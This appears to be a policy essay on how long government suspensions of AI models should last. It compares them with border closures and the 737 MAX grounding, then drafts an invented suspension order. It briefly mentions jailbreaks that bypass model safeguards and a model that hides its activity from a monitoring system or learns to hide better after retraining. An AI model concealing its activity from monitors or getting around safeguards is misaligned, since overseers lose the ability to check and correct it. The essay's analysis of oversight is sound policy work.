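This makes an AI suspension faster to impose and lift, although Anthropic could not say exactly when Fable 5 would return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. But low enforcement costs also remove a reason to end the suspension. Border checks take up police time every day, which gives a finance minister an interest in ending them, whereas keeping a model switched off costs the government almost nothing.

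Officials cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model, so the case for acting early is even stronger than it was for border closures. Closures lost most of their value once the virus was spreading inside a country, but they could still keep out further cases.

It also makes a ban on releasing a model harder to lift. Australia could experiment with reopening because it could close its border again. It paused quarantine-free travel from New Zealand twice in early 2021, during outbreaks there, and fully resumed it within a month each time. A government that allows the release of an open-weight model cannot later undo the release. Even an official who thinks the model is probably safe has good reason to wait for more evidence, so suspensions of open-weight models could last longest.

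Users of a suspended model can often switch to a rival, just as some travellers refused at one German border could enter across another. Anthropic reproduced Amazon's findings with models including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so a US order could not have removed every substitute for that task.

When people can switch to a similar model, suspending one does less to reduce the danger, but it also does less harm to ordinary users, who then have less reason to demand it back. An Australian stranded in Delhi, by contrast, had no substitute for going home. The most capable models may also have no substitute, for either dangerous or ordinary uses. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so suspending it would have deprived both attackers and defenders of a tool they could not easily replace.

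### Revenue, repairs and danger at home

A developer that loses revenue will push hard to get its model back. DW reported that the June order was potentially a major setback for Anthropic's plan to go public later in the year. Stranded Australians had much less influence, and the government kept poor records of who they were. The Parliament of Australia's *DFAT's return of overseas Australians* reports that only 31 entries in the system used to track those waiting to return contained the word "elderly", although auditors identified 9,295 registrants over 69.

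Commercial pressure will probably make AI suspensions shorter, and possibly too short. But it also influenced border closures, when Australian farms and universities won exemptions that divided families did not get. It also works only if the company is willing to deal with the government, and DeepSeek did not cooperate with Italy's regulator. A foreign developer with few paying customers in the country, or a research group that publishes models for free, may not press for a suspension to be lifted at all.

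How long a suspension needs to last depends heavily on the fault. Anthropic's new classifier took about two weeks, and government researchers could test it, whereas nobody could have fixed the virus in that time. But Anthropic distinguishes the jailbreak Amazon found from a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and would presumably take longer to block.

There may be no way to test whether some faults have been fixed. Suppose a government suspends a model for hiding its activity from a monitoring system, one of the grounds in the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer could retrain the model and run the monitoring test again, but the model might pass only because it had become better at hiding. Officials would then be waiting, as the Australian government was in August 2020, for a risk to become "acceptably low" without having defined the term. Australia eventually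 used vaccination rates as a measurable substitute, but no comparable figure exists for a model's honesty.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a severity threshold to separate "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". That would help officials decide when to act, but a fault's severity doesn't determine how hard it is to repair. Whether anyone can test the repair matters more for predicting how long a suspension will last.

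Border closures are meant to keep out a danger from abroad, but a dangerous AI model may be running inside the country that suspends it. The suspension would then burden the government's own companies, workers and voters, which should make the government more reluctant to start it and quicker to end it. Australia's general entry ban mostly burdened foreigners, who could not vote there.

A ban on deployment does not remove a danger inside the company. One of the OpenAI models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so there was no public access to cut off. Suspending a model can also create danger. Axios reported that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Closing a border rarely takes away a tool for fighting the disease, although it can keep out doctors.

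### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Several of these differences suggest that a product withdrawal is a better comparison than a border closure. Like an aircraft, a model has a manufacturer that knows how it works, wants it back in use and can try to repair it. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of such a withdrawal.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, before any other country, according to The Fiji Times' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*. Regulators elsewhere followed, but US officials at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis*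 (2019). On 13 March, President Trump announced that the aircraft would be grounded immediately, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the order shortly afterwards.

The order lasted 616 days, longer than Australia's exit ban did for vaccinated people. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) explains what happened in that time:

1. The FAA worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent review panels, and identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes.
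2. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once. Tests of how it handled failures finished in August 2020.
3. The FAA audited how Boeing had developed the software, and flew the modified aircraft in the week of 29 June 2020.
4. Regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe tested the new pilot training together, using pilots with varied experience.
5. The FAA invited public comments on the design changes and, separately, on the training. Its head, Steve Dickson, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours.
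6. The FAA approved the final design on 17 November 2020 and lifted the grounding the next day. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft and train their pilots before flying it.

Other countries did not automatically follow. European and Canadian regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and China's did so that December, according to PlaneFYI's *Boeing 737 MAX*. China was the first country to ground the MAX and the last major aviation market to bring it back. South China Morning Post's *China’s first Boeing 737 MAX flight takes off after being grounded* reported that passenger flights there resumed nearly four years after the grounding.

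The 737 MAX grounding is a good comparison for a model with an identified flaw, but it gives little reason to expect a quick return. Boeing badly wanted the aircraft back. ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max* notes that Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive Boeing ousted in December 2019, was seen as pressuring the FAA to lift the grounding. The FAA lifted it 11 months after he was ousted. The agency had certified the aircraft before the crashes and been slow to ground it after the second, so a third crash would have been disastrous for the agency as well as the passengers. A regulator's fear of blame can evidently outweigh a manufacturer's pressure, even when engineers can repair the fault.

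The delay may have been justified, since 346 people had died and the investigations had found seven problems. The FAA also had certification standards to test against and decades of experience in deciding when an aircraft is safe enough. An AI regulator has no equivalent, and Anthropic and the US government had not even agreed on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Without such standards, an AI regulator that tried to be as thorough as the FAA could take longer, and one that wanted a quick result would have fewer rules to stop it from rushing.

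The grounding also lacked much of what made border closures difficult. The FAA's order applied to one aircraft type, however urgent the trip, so the agency did not have to decide which passengers deserved an exemption. The June order, by contrast, depended on who the user was, and the partial return of Mythos 5 depended on a list of approved organisations. The 737 MAX is the better guide for deciding whether a repaired model can return, but the border cases are more useful for deciding who should have access and for a ban that covers a whole class of models instead of one with a known fault.

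### The risk of acting too late

Officials who expect a suspension to be hard to end may wait too long to start one, which is a more dangerous mistake than keeping one in place too long. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up" scenario in which leaders take no substantial steps to halt AI development until the technology is very advanced and has already done substantial harm.

There is some evidence that such a fear affects officials. Australia's expert committee did not recommend the Iran ban, partly to avoid raising expectations about further bans. Reviewers of the 2009 swine flu response had complained that nobody knew when to stop screening passengers. But in both cases, the experts also doubted that the measures would work.

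The fear has some basis. The Option Space reports that the United States approved no new commercial reactor between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and 2012, although the accident released very little radiation. Higher regulatory costs and divided public opinion contributed, so the halt was not simply a ban, but a developer could reasonably worry about something similar. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new model releases. An official who accepted that argument would hesitate to use the power again.

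People can die when regulators wait. A grounding between the two 737 MAX crashes, which were 132 days apart, would have saved the 157 people killed in the second. The need for one was less clear in November 2018 than it is now, because investigators were still establishing why the first aircraft had crashed. There is no evidence that regulators held back because they feared a long grounding.

With AI, delay also makes a suspension more disruptive, as Forrester's *Total Recall* warned after the June order. Once companies depend on a model, officials need stronger evidence to justify switching it off, but leaving a dangerous one running may also do more harm. Suspending a model is least disruptive before release or in the first few days after it, when officials know least about the model.

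A short first order would make it easier to act at that point, because officials would be committing to days instead of months. The urgent procedure in the Schengen Borders Code worked this way in 2020, and governments rushed to restore border controls without adequately showing that these were a last resort. Making a suspension easy to start would probably reduce the risk of acting too late, but governments would also use it more often when they did not need to.

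## Drafting a suspension order that can end: a worked example

This case is invented. A developer runs a frontier AI model on its own servers, and customers in 30 countries, including hospitals and banks, use it. Six months after release, a government testing institute in the developer's home country finds that a short series of prompts can bypass the model's safeguards and make it write working attacks on the software that controls power grids. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack. The home country has a law that lets the government suspend a model in an emergency but leaves the terms to the suspension order.

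Officials drafting that order would find little to copy. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system or service in only seven. None of the 40 fully explains when a stopped system may run again.

### Trigger, evidence and signature

The government could act on the test result, before any damage occurs, or wait for a real attack, which would be harder to dispute. Either way, the evidence should concern this specific model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. According to Perez, a judge blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

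An attack on a power grid could kill people, so the draft relies on the test. But a second team must reproduce the result and check that models already on the market do not give the same help. Otherwise the developer could reply, as Anthropic did in June, that suspending its model takes little away from attackers. The developer's safety policy may not make clear when to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a 2025 review of one policy in which the developer promises to take a model off the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger this.

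Either a minister or the head of the testing institute could sign the order. A minister answers to parliament and can weigh the danger against the needs of hospitals. The head of the institute understands the evidence better and has less reason to bargain with the developer over other matters. Chatham House recommends giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. Under the draft, the minister signs after the institute issues a written finding, and the institute decides whether the model has met the exit criterion. The institute may also fear blame for restoring the model, but it has to justify a refusal with test results.

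### What to switch off, and for whom

The order could cover the whole model or only its cybersecurity functions. A partial order would leave most users unaffected, but it would depend on a filter to recognise dangerous requests, and someone has just bypassed that filter. The draft therefore suspends the whole model until the developer has a filter that passes a test.

Many customers use the model in agents, programs that carry out tasks through other software, and instructions that an agent has already sent may still take effect after the model stops. A shutdown can also leave a system in a dangerous state. Perez describes how firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive in 2013, which left no engine running to supply the train's air brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. The draft therefore requires the developer to refuse new tasks at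 once, bring running tasks to a safe end within two hours, and preserve the model's parameters and logs.

Exemptions can go to categories of user or to organisations that officials approve by name. Exempting a category is faster and treats similar users alike, but a list of names gives attackers fewer accounts to steal. The draft exempts hospitals as a category because they could lose patients' records or scheduling systems overnight. They keep access through their existing accounts for tasks connected with patient care, and the developer logs every request. Security researchers need the model's dangerous abilities to test a repair, so the institute approves them by name, whatever their nationality, and they work on isolated computers.

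Other governments could get notice a day before the shutdown or at the moment it begins. A day's notice would give banks time to switch to another model, but a leak would tell attackers how long they had left. The draft notifies all 30 governments when the minister signs. The notice names an official to call and summarises the evidence but omits the prompts. Governments could agree on a template for these notices beforehand. Chatham House points out that the text of an amendment to phase down certain refrigerants was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

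### The arithmetic of renewal

The order could expire after 14 days or three months. The longer period gives the developer time for a difficult repair and lets customers plan, while the shorter one makes the minister reconsider sooner.

Suppose an order lasts a period T, and at each expiry the minister renews it with probability r. The first period is certain, the second happens with probability r, and the third with probability r². The expected duration is therefore T(1 + r + r² + ...), which equals T/(1 − r).

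| Probability of renewal | Expected duration, 14-day periods | Expected duration, three-month periods | Chance of lasting over a year, 14-day periods | Chance of lasting over a year, three-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 28 days | 6 months | Almost none | 6% |
| 0.75 | 56 days | 12 months | Under 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.85 | 93 days | 20 months | 1.5% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 280 days | 60 months | 26% | 81% |

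For comparison, Australia renewed its emergency declaration at eight of nine expiries, a rate of 0.89.

The formula assumes that r stays constant and does not depend on T. Both assumptions are doubtful. A minister who renews the order every fortnight may stop reading the file, and r would then rise. If it rose from 0.85 to about 0.977, a suspension renewed every 14 days would also last 20 months on average, so the shorter period would only add paperwork.

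The probability of renewal may also depend on how much has changed since the last decision, and a repair that takes a year will rarely be finished in any given two weeks. Suppose the chance that the order lasts another three months is 85% however often the minister reviews it. The chance of renewal at each 14-day expiry would then be about 97.5%, and the expected duration would fall only from 20 months to about 19. Short periods therefore do little to shorten an order that continues because the fault is still there, though they help a great deal when an order continues because nobody has to think about it.

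### What studies of sunset clauses found

A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date. The evidence is mixed on whether legislators renew temporary laws by habit, as opponents of such clauses argue. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarises a study of temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Most of them expired, but their share of all new laws rose from 3.49% in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth, so legislators were also passing them more readily.

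Some Israeli emergency measures lasted long past their first expiry date. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) reports that a pandemic measure allowing the security service to track phones was first limited to 21 days, and that extensions kept it in force into January 2021. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset has renewed it every year since.

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that may explain this. The researchers asked 1,206 Israelis whether to let the security service use physical means in interrogations. Of those who read that the policy was new, 59.2% approved it. Of those who read that it was already in force, 74.8% approved an extension, although they had no information on whether it worked. Approval was about the same whether the policy had been in force for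 six months or five years.

That result suggests r is high from the first renewal but does not keep rising, which would favour short periods. However, each person decided only once, so the experiment could not show what happens when the same minister signs for the tenth time. The participants were also members of the public answering a question about terrorism.

Temporary measures may also be easier to start, but a government should not count on an expiry date to win over opponents. When Motsenok and colleagues offered a shorter period to people who had refused, about 11% changed their minds. But people who saw only one proposal were not significantly more likely to approve a new policy if it was temporary. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about laws with no sunset clause, a fixed expiry date, or an expiry that depended on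 an evaluation. Neither kind of sunset raised overall support.

How a sunset clause works in practice seems to matter more than whether a law has one. Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* summarises a study of US states which concluded that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice. Cicero Institute's *New Research* singles out Tennessee's strict design, under which agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The study of US states measured economic effects, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency orders.

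Short periods also have drawbacks. Kysar (2011) argues for a general presumption against temporary laws, partly because they make planning difficult and let lawmakers extract more from interest groups. A 14-day order would give the minister up to 26 chances a year to demand something from the developer, while a bank that had relied on the model would not know whether to pay for a substitute. Gersen, who studied laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thinks temporary laws should be the normal choice in some fields, although they can also serve political ends.

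Under the draft, a suspension lasts 14 days, and the minister can renew it up to three times. Each renewal requires a test result less than a week old. After day 56, only a court can extend the suspension, by up to three months at a time and after hearing both sides. If the chance of each renewal (r) is 0.85, suspensions would last about 45 days on average before any court extension, and 61% would run the full 56.

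The order also bars the minister from issuing a new order for the same fault, which is how Schengen governments restarted their time limits. The drilling case shows why this ban has to be explicit. According to Perez, the Interior Department withdrew the moratorium that the judge had blocked and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that the judge's ruling covered only the first.

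### Exit criterion, restoration and report

The exit criterion could be a test of the repair or a comparison with other models. The test would require the developer to block the reported technique in at least 99% of attempts, and would give two outside teams five days to look for another technique that gives similar help. The developer can work towards this standard and a court can check the result. Passing would not prove the model safe, however. Anthropic said that its own staff, outside organisations and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past some of them within days. But a developer might never meet a criterion that demanded safeguards nobody could bypass.

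Under the comparison, the suspension would end once other available models gave attackers as much help. The comparison measures what the suspension still achieves, but the developer could meet it without repairing anything if rivals released equally dangerous models. The draft makes the test, rather than the comparison, the exit criterion, and requires the minister to publish the comparison at each renewal. If other models give attackers as much help by then, the government has to explain why it is suspending only this one.

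The institute can approve a repair before it understands why the safeguards failed. US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. As Perez notes, they let it fly again once airlines had modified the battery system, without waiting for the accident investigation to finish.

Restoring everything at once would be simpler and would give no customer a head start, but restoring the model in stages would limit the damage if the repair failed. Under the draft, everyone gets the model back on the day it passes the test, but without its cybersecurity functions. Those functions return seven days later unless the institute reports a new failure, so officials cannot leave the model partly restored by doing nothing.

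The draft requires the government to publish a short report three days before each expiry, covering the latest tests and the effects on users, and a full review within 60 days of the suspension's end. The short report comes early enough to influence the decision on renewal. Kotler Hadari quotes a researcher's complaint that Knesset members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate about extending a law. The full review can draw on all the evidence, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviewing emergencies without assigning blame so that staff speak honestly.

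### If the developer repairs the fault in 18 days

The developer submits a new filter on day 13. The minister renews the order the next day because testing has just begun. The filter passes on day 18, and customers get the model back without its cybersecurity functions. Those functions return on day 25, three days before the order would have expired.

The expiry date hardly matters here, because a three-month order with the same exit criterion would have ended on the same day. But the minister could use the renewal on day 14 to obtain something else from the developer, such as early access to its next model. A condition in the renewal that was not in the first order would be a sign of this. The developer might quietly accept such a condition to get the model back sooner, so the draft requires the minister to publish every undertaking.

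### If nobody can show that the fault is gone

The developer submits three filters, and the outside teams get past all three. The minister renews the suspension on days 14, 28 and 42, and on day 56 the case goes to court. The judge has no better way of testing the model than the institute does. Refusing an extension would return to service a model that may still help people attack power grids, but repeatedly granting three-month extensions would turn the emergency suspension into an effectively permanent ban.

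The draft's most serious failure is that it can force a decision without supplying the missing evidence. Limiting the model to approved organisations might be a tolerable compromise, though stolen accounts would remain a risk. The government could also seek permanent withdrawal under ordinary law after a full inquiry.

Two consecutive reports without a new test would show that renewal had become routine. A change in the pass mark would be another warning. Officials who lowered it might be looking for an excuse to restore the model, and officials who raised it after the developer had nearly passed might never have intended to restore it.

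### If one major country refuses to join

One of the 30 countries has a data centre with a copy of the model. Its government considers the evidence weak and orders the local operator to keep the service running. The developer's home government can punish the developer but cannot send anyone to switch off the machines. The operator might give in if it depends on chips or software from the home country, but using that dependence as pressure could turn the disagreement over one model into a trade dispute.

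Attackers elsewhere could hide their location or open accounts in the country that refused the order, while hospitals and banks in the other 29 countries obeyed it. The first sign would be a jump in new accounts in the country that refused, especially ones with foreign payment cards. The operator would have those figures but might not share them.

The home government could ask a country that will not shut down the whole model to do less, such as blocking new accounts from abroad or turning off the cybersecurity functions. If the country refuses even that, the minister would have to show at the next renewal that the suspension still keeps the model from enough attackers to justify the burden on everyone else, a judgement for which the draft has no formula.
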